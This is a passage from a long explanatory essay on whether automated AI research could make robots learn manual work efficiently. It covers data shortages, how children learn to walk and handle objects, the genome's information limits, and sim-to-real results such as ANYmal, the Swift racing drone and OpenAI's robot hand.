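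Companies may also refuse to share recordings of how they work. Forethought answers that an AI developer could pay more than a company ever expects to earn, or train a model that only that company may use. In a footnote, Forethought admits that bargaining could still fail, using the example of three firms in the sandwich industry that earn $1 a year each. If two sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $5. The third firm then controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4, so each firm has a reason to hold out.

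Four months is a reasonable estimate for the recording alone. Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their job, he would expect developers to need months of data to begin, fail in the first round of training, and then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such delays would add up to several years.

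### Whether the loop would run short of data first

Reed's more basic objection is that sample efficiency does not help when the relevant data do not exist. In the formula for a more efficient method, L(kD), a larger k makes up for a smaller D, but if D is zero, kD is also zero. He thinks D is close to zero for most economically interesting tasks, because the internet has descriptions of them but no record of anyone doing them.

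Reed's best argument is that an automated researcher can't choose between two learning algorithms without seeing which one learns real tasks better. Without real tasks, it can only compare test scores, which can rise without any improvement in skill. Reed cites a coding benchmark on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders had accepted. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

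For manual work, though, D is not zero. Companies have hundreds of thousands of hours of robot recordings, most of them from package sorting, and millions of hours of recordings of people. Forethought's plan also includes some real tasks for checking. Judging a folded shirt is much easier than judging Reed's example, an AI system that learns to become president. Reed accepts that an AI company could collect physical data by running its own factories, but he claims that progress would then go at the speed of the factories. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long progress would take.

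Other sceptics think a shortage of data could hold up AI research before it produces any new learning algorithm. Patel observes that developers still need huge numbers of expert examples for each skill. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI models, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce human experts, and that rushing it would "just produce slop". Forethought itself finds it plausible that a lack of data will significantly delay the automation of AI research.

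Forethought also expects two slowdowns once the explosion is under way. AI systems would have to master techniques they had invented themselves, without the millions of human-written explanations that taught them the current ones. They would also have to produce training data that is better than anything human experts can supply. Forethought argues that these slowdowns would affect every step about equally, so progress would still accelerate. Two successive advances that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and six weeks. Forethought considers it unlikely that the explosion would take more than twice as long.

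That reply assumes the loop will start. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter suggests that it might not, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and acquiring that judgement may already require roughly human sample efficiency. The loop would then need from the start what it is supposed to produce. The essay answers that AI systems could make up for slow learning by working quickly, in large numbers and with constant checking, while people did the parts for which there was little data.

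Computing power could be a tighter limit than data. Some improvements yield large gains only when training uses a lot of compute. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design with a small amount of training compute and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much. If much of past progress came from improvements like this, automated AI research with a fixed stock of chips would advance more slowly than the historical trend. Forethought concedes that this could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. In that case, robot learning would still benefit from gains like the tenfold one at Q Labs, but they would arrive at the pace of ordinary research.

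## What human and animal motor learning shows

No algorithm yet learns manual work from as little data as a person does, but Forethought expects automated research to produce one. Children are the main reason to think such an algorithm is possible. They learn to walk, use a spoon and put on a coat within a few years, so the need for huge datasets comes from current algorithms, not the tasks. How far this applies to robots depends on how much experience children get and how much of the skill they inherit.

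### How much practice a child gets

For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), the psychologist Karen Adolph and her colleagues filmed infants during free play and found that they averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, reports that the 151 infants were moving for only about a third of the time. At these hourly rates, an infant would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times in six hours, or half a waking day.

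Children take their first steps at 12 months on average, though some do so at 8 months and others at 18. As Franchak and Adolph (2024), in *An update of the development of motor behavior*, explain, they improve fastest over the next three to six months. At the playroom rate, that period contains

14,000 steps × 90 to 180 days ≈ 1.3 to 2.5 million steps

and 9,000 to 18,000 falls, in 540 to 1,080 hours of play. Adolph and her colleagues call this amount of practice "immense", and in steps it is. In hours, it is about a tenth of the data behind *π0* or less.

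Skill with the hands takes longer to develop. Infants first manage to touch an object they reach for when they are 11 to 24 weeks old. By 12 months they handle objects for 40% to 60% of their waking day and come across dozens of different ones an hour. At nine months a child may still pick up a spoon by the bowl instead of the handle. Even four-year-olds often fail to use an underhand grip to pick up a spoon that points the wrong way.

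A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has by the age of five had

12 hours × 365 days × 5 years ≈ 22,000 hours

of experience of every kind. If the child handled objects for 40% to 60% of that time, hands-on experience would come to between 9,000 and 13,000 hours. That is on the high side, since newborns handle very little.

| Experience | Hours | Relative to a five-year-old's waking life |
|---|---|---|
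| *π0*, robot recordings | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Five-year-old, handling objects | 9,000–13,000 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Five-year-old, awake | 22,000 | 1 |
| Eighteen-year-old, awake 14 hours a day | 92,000 | 4 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 23 |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | 1,000,000 | 46 |

Measured this way, robot companies are not short of data. *π0* had about as many hours of recordings as a five-year-old has spent handling things, and Generalist has more than five times as many hours as an eighteen-year-old has been awake. The eighteen-year-old is the better comparison for ordinary manual work, because a five-year-old lacks the skill for a job in a laundry, for example.

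An hour of Generalist's data probably teaches a robot less than an hour of play teaches a child, whatever the algorithm, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Generalist's algorithm is 23 times less efficient than a child. The child's hours all come from one body, whose eyes, joints and skin sense the same event at the same moment. The child also chooses what to try next, and may drop a spoon ten times to see what happens. Most of Generalist's hours show other people's hands doing jobs they already knew.

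### Learning to drive and to operate a robot

Adults learn to operate new machines much faster than infants learn to walk. A British learner driver typically passes the test after about 45 hours of lessons and 20 hours of private practice. But a 17-year-old learner has already been awake for more than 70,000 hours, so the 65 hours are only the time needed to add one skill to a brain that has already learned a great deal. The fair comparison is with a pretrained robot policy learning a new task, and that gap is smaller than one might expect. Xiaomi's policy reached 75% success on new tasks with under ten hours of demonstrations for each. The driver's advantage is reliability, because driving requires a success rate far above 75%.

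Teleoperation gives a more direct comparison, because the person and the policy control the same machine. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even a superintelligent AI would not quickly solve robotics, partly because robot hands are weak and can feel very little. A reader replies in the comments that after an intelligence explosion all robotics would become "no harder than teleoperated robotics". The reader argues that people become good at operating an unfamiliar robot "after hours not years of practice", and that an AI that could not do the same would hardly be the result of a true intelligence explosion. On this view, the AI would not need to invent a new way of training robots, because it could operate them directly.

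The argument is attractive because the hardware stays fixed. If a person can fold a sheet by teleoperating a pair of grippers, the grippers are good enough and only the controller is missing. The commenter recalls an old video of a teleoperated robot folding sheets and clearing a table in a messy house. Robot companies' demonstrations are stronger evidence because they consist of thousands of hours of such work.

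The commenter has no measurements to support "hours", though the figure is plausible for simple jobs. As with driving, the estimate covers only the time an adult needs to adapt to new controls after decades of using their hands. Some operators also stand next to the robot and watch the table directly, so they see more than its cameras capture.

The weakest step in the teleoperation argument is the assumption that a system smarter than people must also learn new controls as quickly as they do. AI could become superhuman at writing and testing AI software while remaining a slow learner. Forethought itself expects AI to be less sample-efficient than people when it first matches them at AI research. The teleoperation argument therefore shows how valuable human-level sample efficiency would be, since a new machine would need only a few days of practice data, but it gives no independent reason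 to expect AI to reach that level.

### Whether evolution did the training

Newborn animals suggest a different explanation for how little data children seem to need, which is that some motor skill is inborn. In *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development*, undisturbed foals first stood 16 to 111 minutes after birth. Aerts, Mielke and colleagues (2023), in *Early Development of Locomotion in the Term Piglet Model*, found that piglets' gait, adjusted for body size, stopped changing after four hours. They add that wildebeest calves can gallop with the herd within minutes. Probably no algorithm could learn to gallop from a few minutes of data, so these animals must be born with most of the skill.

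Counting from birth also gives a misleading comparison of how quickly species learn to walk. *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans* (2009) compared 24 species of mammal and counted from conception. Adult brain mass alone accounted for 94% of the variation in when they began to walk, and humans began no later than their brain size predicts. Sheep and elk stay in the womb for longer, but their brains do not mature unusually fast, according to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*. Foals are therefore poor evidence for fast learning, although they show that an animal can inherit most of a motor skill.

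In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes this into a general objection. He starts from the same puzzle about data. One system for answering questions about images had trained on more than 10 million questions with answers. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to ask as many. Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from the genome, whereas many researchers inferred that children must have a much better learning algorithm. One of his examples is deer mice. Different species dig burrows of very different shapes, and pups raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

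Zador describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution changes the genome over generations by favoring animals that leave more offspring. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its own life by changing the connections in its brain. An artificial network that starts from random parameters has to get from a single dataset what animals get from both loops. Comparing that dataset with a child's 22,000 hours therefore leaves out the information evolution accumulated over quadrillions of lives.

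The objection is especially strong for movement. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. If so, people's ability to learn string theory is better evidence of a general learning algorithm than their ability to catch a ball. Driving falls somewhere in between, because cars are new but our ancestors all had to move around without hitting things.

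Psychologists who study infants think Zador's side overstates how much is built in. Franchak and Adolph deny that walking is hardwired. A few minutes of daily stepping practice leads infants to walk weeks earlier, and infants whose families bind them in a traditional Tajik cradle walk later than the international norm. Newborns make stepping movements that seem to vanish by two months, probably because their legs become too heavy to lift. The steps return at once if someone holds the infant in water, which counts against earlier researchers' view that they vanish because the brain matures.

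These findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Brain growth can explain why a foal walks on its first day and a child after a year. Practice shifts a child's first steps by weeks and determines how well the child walks afterwards. Genes also contribute to differences between children. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking*, a study of more than 70,000 infants, links a genetic tendency to walk late with larger motor areas in the newborn brain.

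### What fits in 750 megabytes

There is a limit to how much evolution could have passed on. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, and each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ nucleotides × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

Zador compares the genome's capacity with what a full wiring diagram of the brain would need. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits:

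10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460,000 gigabytes

The genome is about 600,000 times too small to describe the brain's whole network, even if every nucleotide were used for it. It could not hold a large artificial network either. The largest version of RT-2 has 55 billion parameters, which take up 110 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 150 times the genome's capacity. So evolution cannot have given children a finished network the way a company installs a policy on a robot.

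The genome can hold instructions for building a brain and rules for changing it with experience. The instructions can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size. Rat pups inherit the ability to map their surroundings, and it works the first time they leave the nest, but they have to explore each place to map it.

Zador's own calculation answers a good part of his objection. Evolution did a great deal of training, but it produced a compact program, and AI researchers also write compact programs. The code that defines and trains a neural network usually takes up a few megabytes at most. If a good learning rule and wiring plan fit in the genome, an AI system could in principle write an equivalent without collecting hundreds of millions of years of animal experience.

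The reply works less well for simple skills. A network with a million parameters takes up only 2 megabytes, so the genome has room for hundreds of them. Walking may need even less. In two simulation studies of infant learning, robots walked using a program with only about 40 adjustable numbers. Evolution could easily have given foals a nearly complete walking controller, but it could not have done the same for every human manual skill, because some, such as folding T-shirts, are ones our ancestors never practiced.

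Another difficulty is that a learning rule would need only a small part of the 750 megabytes. The rest could encode many useful assumptions about how objects move, what a hand is for and what deserves attention, and these might be why 22,000 hours are enough. If so, researchers would have to discover a long list of such assumptions, which could take far longer than finding one algorithm. Models pretrained on the web may already have learned some of them.

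Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, give more weight to experience after birth. They note that a newborn can barely move, but its senses already work and many of its brain networks resemble an adult's. They propose that infants spend their helpless months learning general patterns by watching and listening, much as developers pretrain a model before adapting it to particular tasks. They estimate that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, or 1.3 million in the first year. They also cite simulated agents that adapted more easily to several movement tasks after first watching without acting. This is still a hypothesis, and Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that macaques pose a problem for it, because they are helpless for a shorter time but seem to end up with similar visual representations.

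### Bodies, reflexes and touch

Some of a child's learning efficiency may come from the body. Ossmy, Han and colleagues calculate in *Walking and falling* (2024) that a fall at adult size and walking speed involves 18 times as much energy as an infant's. Infants usually go back to playing within two seconds of a fall. An adult-sized robot that fell 100 times a day would soon need repairs, so it would have to practise far more cautiously.

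That caution could make its learning worse. In the same study, the researchers trained a simulated robot 12,500 separate times on paths that real infants had walked, varying the penalty for falling. The robot learned best with no penalty, and the benefit was greatest on paths it had not practised. The earlier *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) trained teams of simulated football robots on different walking paths. The team that learned from infants' winding, stop-and-start paths consistently beat the teams that learned from lines, circles and squares, over 1,000 matches against each. Both results suggest that children learn quickly partly because their practice is varied and their mistakes have little consequence. Simulation can provide both conditions, so robots could gain some of the child's advantage without a new learning algorithm.

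The spinal cord also reduces what the brain has to learn about walking. In the control scheme that Aerts and colleagues use, the brain sends a simple signal that varies in strength, and spinal circuits called central pattern generators turn it into coordinated activity in the muscles of every joint. The brain therefore learns to steer a system that already produces the rhythm of walking, whereas a policy that outputs every joint angle has to learn the rhythm too. Engineers can give a robot something similar, such as the 40-number walking program, which takes a destination and computes where the feet should go. This helps less with hands, because folding a shirt has no repeating rhythm for such a circuit to supply.

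Touch is harder to replace. The human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, so a child who handles a jar for an hour feels forces that most robot recordings leave out. Teleoperation weakens this objection, as it does the one about bodies, because an operator who feels nothing through the controls can still fold shirts with a robot's grippers, if clumsily. However, the operator has learned how cloth behaves through a lifetime of touching it, and a policy trained only on that operator's recordings lacks this experience.

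### From a possible algorithm to a known one

The human example shows only that a learner with at most 750 megabytes of inherited information, a human body and human senses can do ordinary manual work after about 92,000 waking hours. It is less certain that a learner with a robot's body and senses could do the same, though teleoperation makes it likely for many tasks.

This evidence doesn't show that research will find the algorithm, or how long the search would take. People knew from birds that flight was possible long before the first powered aeroplane flew in 1903. AI researchers have had the human brain as an example since the field began, but they still don't know how it learns so much from so little data.

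Evolution is the only search known to have succeeded, and it took hundreds of millions of years. Zador thinks an artificial version may be much faster. One reason to agree is that natural selection uses very little information from each life, roughly whether the animal survived and how many offspring it had, whereas a researcher can examine every mistake a network makes.

But evolution tested every candidate in a real body in the real world, and an AI system would need some substitute for that. Testing whether a new algorithm learns as well as a child requires giving it experience comparable to a child's and then seeing what it can do. Recordings could only partly replace that experience, because the algorithm could not choose what to try next. A simulator that ran a thousand times faster than real time could get through 22,000 hours in less than a day, but it would be useful for this test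 only if its cups and shirts behaved enough like real ones.

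## Skills learned in simulation: walking, drone racing and in-hand manipulation

For some robots, simulators that run about a thousand times faster than real time have existed for years. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used one on an ordinary desktop computer to train policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, then ran them on the real machine. Other researchers have used similar methods to race drones and to turn a cube in a robot hand. Nearly all the practice was simulated, so these skills are the best evidence so far that software can replace recordings from robots.

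### How a policy gets from a simulator to a robot

A robot simulator is a program that calculates how a machine moves. Engineers enter the shape and mass of each part, the position of each joint and the shape of the ground. The program then calculates the motion in steps of a few thousandths of a second. At each step it adds up the forces from gravity, the motors and any contact, and uses the laws of mechanics to compute where every part will be next.

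The policy learns by reinforcement learning, as it would on a real robot, but a simulated fall does no damage. The program can also reset the robot at once and run many robots side by side. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of ANYmals on one graphics chip in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground, and they then moved the policies to the real robot.

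Each simulated robot needs a reward. For walking on rough ground, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, added up seven terms with different weights. One of the two largest depends on v, the robot's speed in the direction of the command, in metres per second. When v is below 0.6, the term is

exp(−2(v − 0.6)²)

and above that it is 1. A robot standing still gets 0.49, and one moving at 0.3 metres per second gets 0.84. Other terms penalise jerky steps, strain on the motors and knocks to the body. The computer can calculate all of this because the exact speed and position of every part are already in the simulator. Choosing the terms takes human work, though language models can now write rewards too. Hwangbo and colleagues needed about two days of tuning for walking and about a week for getting up after a fall, mostly to stop the robot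 from doing it in ways that could damage the hardware.

A policy that walks well in the simulator may still fall over in the laboratory. The simulated masses and friction are never exactly right, and reinforcement learning tends to find movements that work only because of such errors. Domain randomization is a way to reduce this reality gap by training the policy in many simulators, each wrong in a different way. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used it to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Most were drawn afresh for each rollout and then stayed fixed until it ended. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

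E_μ [ E_τ [ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ], with μ ~ ρ and τ ~ p(τ | π, μ)

Here μ is one set of physical parameters, ρ is the distribution they come from, τ is a rollout and r is the reward at each step. The inner average is the policy's expected total reward with one puck and table. The outer average is over all the pucks and tables that ρ can produce, so a policy that works only with slippery pucks scores badly.

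Peng and colleagues also gave the policy a memory of its recent movements. If a push moves the puck less than usual, the policy can push harder next time. However, Hwangbo and colleagues point out that a policy trained with randomization may perform worse on the actual robot because it has to work on many possible ones.

Some of the random quantities would be very useful to a robot that could measure them, such as how slippery the ground is. Lee and colleagues found that a policy with access only to the robot's own sensors failed to learn to walk on rough ground at all. They therefore trained two policies. The first, the teacher, received the exact height of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction, and learned by reinforcement learning in about 12 hours. The second, the student, received only readings from the joints and a motion sensor over the last two seconds.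 It learned in about four hours by minimising

(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where ā and a are the actions of teacher and student, and l̄ and l are their internal summaries of the ground. The second term pushes the student to work out from the feel of its last few steps what the teacher received directly.

The student learned through DAgger, with the teacher making the corrections instead of a human. Because the teacher is a program, millions of corrections require only computing time. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) traces the approach to an earlier method called "learning by cheating".

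The remaining step is to fit the simulator to the real machine, which engineers call system identification. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, with delays that are hard to write equations for. An earlier model of them had nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues instead had the robot move its legs for a little under four minutes and recorded all 12 joints 400 times a second:

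4 minutes × 60 seconds × 400 × 12 joints ≈ 1.15 million samples

The researchers trained a small network on these recordings to predict the force each joint would produce, and put it inside the simulator. They also trained one policy with an idealised motor model and another with a hand-built model that they had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. The method's success depended on having a few minutes of real data that covered the part the equations got wrong.

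### Walking

The 2019 policies were for flat ground. ANYmal reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% above its previous record, and got up from all nine awkward positions the researchers placed it in. Training used about 250 million simulated steps and took roughly four hours. The policies still worked three months later, after the researchers had changed some of the hardware.

A year later Lee and colleagues took the robot outdoors. Their simulator had only hard ground, shaped into hills, steps and stairs, and the terrain became more difficult as the policy improved. The real robot still walked through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. It never failed in a forest where the best hand-designed controller failed often. The policy also controlled two robots without a failure during four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

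The student network has only about 158,000 parameters and runs 400 times a second on the robot's own processor, much faster than large models such as RT-2.

The 2020 policy had no cameras, and Lee and colleagues concede that the robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) added a map of the ground's height. Because the map can be wrong, for example when something soft looks solid, the student policy learned to combine it with measurements from the legs. When the robot stepped on an obstacle that gave way, the policy lowered its estimate of the ground's height.

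By 2026, training a four-legged robot to walk had become routine enough that an AI agent could do much of the work. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes an agent that ran more than 70 simulated experiments on a workstation with four graphics chips, while a person set the broad direction. The best policy stayed upright to the end of 97% of its rollouts. Stairs were still a problem because the simulator kept freezing on terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes. According to *TAR* (2025), teacher–student training is now widespread for four-legged robots, but a student that has no cameras and must feel its way has trouble stepping over obstacles.

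Developers now use much the same method to train humanoid robots to walk. Two legs leave less room for error than four, but the body is still made of rigid parts with known masses, and the feet are the main points of contact.

### Drone racing

Professional drone racers steer small four-propeller aircraft through gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour, watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous system that raced three human champions on a 75-metre track with seven gates.

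One part of Swift estimates the drone's position from its camera and motion sensor. The policy takes this estimate and the position of the next gate, and outputs the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate. Training rewarded the policy for progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly, and penalised it for crashing. It used 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, and took 50 minutes on a workstation.

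The first simulator did not reproduce the blurred camera images and drifting position estimates that occur at racing speed. The researchers therefore flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while an external tracking system measured its true position. From the recordings, they built one model of the errors in the position estimate and another of the accelerations the simulator had failed to predict. They added both to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

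Swift was trained without domain randomization of the drone's physics. In simulated tests with realistic air forces or sensor errors, a policy trained with domain randomization could not complete a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with Swift is not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave the other methods Swift's model of sensor errors, all improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

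Swift won 15 of 25 races, won most of its races against each champion, and set the fastest race time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and its motion sensor measured accelerations that the pilots could not feel. The pilots, however, had a camera with four times the refresh rate and could carry on after a crash, which Swift had never practised. A change in lighting might also have stopped Swift from recognising the gates.

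In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology also beat human champions, at a competition in Abu Dhabi. But flying through a known series of gates as fast as possible is a narrow skill, and Swift did not even react to its opponent.

### Turning objects in one hand

OpenAI tried simulation on a harder problem, turning a block in the palm of a robot hand until it faced a requested direction. Its Dactyl system controlled the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and can move in 24 independent ways. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the reward at each step was the reduction in the angle left to turn, with 5 points for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. The simulation ran on 384 computers with 16 processor cores each and produced about two years of experience per hour.

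The researchers knew their simulator was crude. It treated the soft fingertips as rigid and applied force directly to the joints, which tendons pull in the real hand. They varied the size of the block by up to 5%, its mass by up to 50%, friction by up to 30% and the damping of the joints from 0.3 to 3 times the measured value. They left out the hand's touch sensors because the readings, which depend on things like air pressure and temperature, were too hard to simulate.

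*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) repeats the main result from earlier work. In ten trials, the real hand reached an average of 18.8 targets in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. In the simulator, the average was 43.4 out of a maximum of 50. The transfer was also fragile. When OpenAI reran the same policy after changing the hand and its surroundings, the average fell to 4.0.

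The Rubik's cube project dealt with this using automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulator set to measured values. The program widens a parameter's range when the policy does well at its edge, such as with the heaviest cube so far, and narrows it when the policy does badly. On the block task, this raised the real hand's average to 32 targets. For the cube, OpenAI trained for several months on 64 graphics chips and 920 computers, which produced about 13,000 years of experience.

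An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the turns. The test sequence, equivalent to solving a fully scrambled cube, needed 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. With a special cube that measured the angles of its faces, the hand completed the sequence in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. When it used camera images to estimate the angles instead, it never finished and got halfway twice. A policy trained with hand-chosen randomization never got halfway, even with the special cube.

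If every move were equally likely to fail, completing 43 moves in 20% of trials would mean a success rate of about 96.3% per move. Completing them in 99% of trials would require 99.98% per move. A policy can therefore be quite good at each move but still far from reliable at the whole task.

The amount of practice was enormous:

13,000 years × 8,766 hours ≈ 114 million hours

That is about 5,000 times as long as a five-year-old has been awake, and all of it went into learning to manipulate one toy with one hand. The simulator made experience so easy to generate that efficiency mattered much less, but it did not make the learning itself more efficient.

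The policy learned to adapt, within limits. In simulation, it flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice within a trial than on the first attempt, which suggests that its memory held information about the particular cube. The real hand could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together.

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article about the company's later return to robots, cites co-founder Wojciech Zaremba's explanation that robotics had no supply of data like the text on the internet. The team had just generated 13,000 years of simulated experience, but it covered very little, and people would have had to build a new simulation for each new kind of object and task. In terms of Forethought's distinction between quantity and coverage, OpenAI had enough data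 for one skill but still lacked coverage. By September 2026, Huxiu reports, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was saying that the company would build humanoid robots.

Other laboratories continued the work on robotic hands. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes DeXtreme, which used graphics chips to train a policy for a cheaper four-fingered hand. It also describes Visual Dexterity, in which a student policy learned to turn objects of unfamiliar shapes with the hand facing downwards, so that the palm could not hold them up. More recent projects measure the real hand as well as randomising its properties in simulation. One uses data that the robot collects by itself to learn how each joint really moves.

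In November 2026 the survey still described reinforcement learning in simulation as the main method for turning objects in the hand, partly because demonstrations are hard to provide. An operator who cannot feel the object has trouble rolling it between robot fingers, so good recordings would be hard to get even with a large budget. For this skill, simulation is therefore more than a cheaper substitute for teleoperation.

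### What the successes have in common

| Skill | Simulated practice | Real recordings used to fit the simulator | Result on the real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, flat ground, 2019 | 250 million steps | Under 4 minutes of joint movement | No failure in a five-minute test |
| ANYmal, rough ground, 2020 | About 800 million steps for the teacher | Joint movements, for the motor model | No failure in four one-hour missions |
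| Swift, 2023 | 120 million steps | About 50 seconds of flight, plus logs for other parts of the model | 15 wins in 25 races |
| Rubik's cube, 2019 | 13,000 years | Hand movements, for calibration | 2 full solves in 10 trials |

All of these machines consist mainly of rigid parts whose size and approximate mass are known to their builders. The equations for rigid bodies are old, accurate and quick to compute. They would also apply to a laundry robot's arms, but not to the shirt it handles, because cloth bends and folds.

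The number of contacts also seems to matter. A racing drone touches nothing unless it crashes, and a walking robot usually touches only the ground, with its feet. The hand touches the cube with several fingers and the palm at once, while the cube's 26 pieces rub against each other. The hand had far worse results than the other two despite far more practice. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

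ANYmal's success in mud and snow shows that a simulator does not have to include everything the robot will meet. One likely reason is that walking tolerates error. If a foot lands a few centimetres from the ideal spot, the next step can make up for it. Turning a Rubik's cube tolerates less error, because a face that is slightly out of line stops the faces next to it from turning.

The rewards were also easy to compute, because speed, distance to a gate and the angle of a cube are single numbers that the simulator already produces. Each policy learned one skill. Hwangbo and colleagues found that a network from one training session did not generalise to other tasks, so walking and getting up needed separate policies. Ordinary manual work would need simulations of thousands of objects, many of them soft, and a reward for each job.

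Vedder is nonetheless highly confident that the winning approach will be to copy real scenes into conventional physics simulators, train policies there and transfer them to the real world. Walking, drone racing and in-hand manipulation support his view for tasks where good equations describe the physics and it is obvious how to score performance. They provide much less evidence about tasks involving clothes and food.

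### Whether these policies used no real data

Researchers call a transfer "zero-shot" when a policy runs on the robot without further training there. The transfers to ANYmal and OpenAI's hand were zero-shot in this sense. No person demonstrated walking or turning a cube, and the policies were never trained on the real machines. Swift's transfer was not quite zero-shot, because its final training used errors recorded on the real track.

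In a wider sense, all of the policies depended on a great deal of information from the world. The most general part is the laws of mechanics, which physicists worked out through centuries of experiments. An AI system can use these laws without repeating the experiments, and they apply to every rigid object, including ones that no robot has touched. It is fair to count this as a reduction in the data needed, as with Park's proposal to build known physics into the learning system.

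Measurements of a particular machine are harder to apply to others. Hwangbo and colleagues took ANYmal's masses from its design files, expected errors of up to about 20%, and allowed for them by training on 30 slightly different versions of the robot. Lee and colleagues had to train a separate motor model for each of their two generations of ANYmal. Swift's simulator also contained models of air resistance, the battery and the flight controller, all fitted to data from real flights, so the 50 seconds were only the last part of the real data it used.

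Some information from the real world reached the policies through the researchers. Akkaya and colleagues report that the original Dactyl required months of repeatedly adjusting the random ranges and testing on the physical hand. The test results were not used as training data, but the team used each failure to decide what to change in the simulator. An AI system working only on computers would not have had that information. Automatic randomization removed much of the manual tuning, but OpenAI still had to test the resulting policies on the hand. Because these trials were expensive, OpenAI limited one comparison to seven policies with ten trials each.

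The measurements for walking and flying took minutes, so an automated research loop could collect them with very little robot time. Testing whether the policies worked took longer. ANYmal spent four hours underground in competition, and Swift flew 483 timed laps during its week at the track.

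## Why contact and touch are hard to simulate

When a robot handles an object, the result depends on the forces at the few small patches where its fingers touch the object. Simulators calculate these forces much less reliably than the swing of a leg or the flight of a drone. The reality gap is therefore wider for manipulation, and a policy that picks up a jar every time in simulation may drop it in a real kitchen.

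### Sticking and slipping

The usual rule for friction, named after the eighteenth-century physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, is

Fₜ ≤ μFₙ

The friction force Fₜ acts along the surface where two objects touch. It takes whatever value keeps the surfaces from sliding, up to the limit μFₙ, where Fₙ is the force pressing them together and μ is a number that depends on the materials. If holding them still would take more force than this limit, they slip.

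Suppose a gripper holds a half-kilogram jar, which weighs 4.9 newtons, between two fingers that each press with 5 newtons. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, the fingers can support 2 × 0.5 × 5 = 5 newtons, enough to hold the jar. If μ is actually 0.45, perhaps because the glass is damp, they can support only 4.5 newtons and the jar falls. By contrast, a 10% error in a drone's air resistance would usually shift its path only slightly. Training with randomised friction would teach the policy to squeeze harder, which is fine for a jar but may crush a paper cup.

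The simulator also has to work out which contacts are sticking. The essay *Fifty Failures a Day* gives the example of five fingertips around a jam jar, each of which can be sticking, slipping, rolling or letting go. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, each with different equations. A 1991 result showed that the core problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Simulators therefore simplify the problem. MuJoCo, which many robotics researchers use, treats every surface as a very stiff spring and lets objects sink slightly into each other. A person watching would not notice the error, but reinforcement learning can exploit it.

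### Putting a peg in a hole

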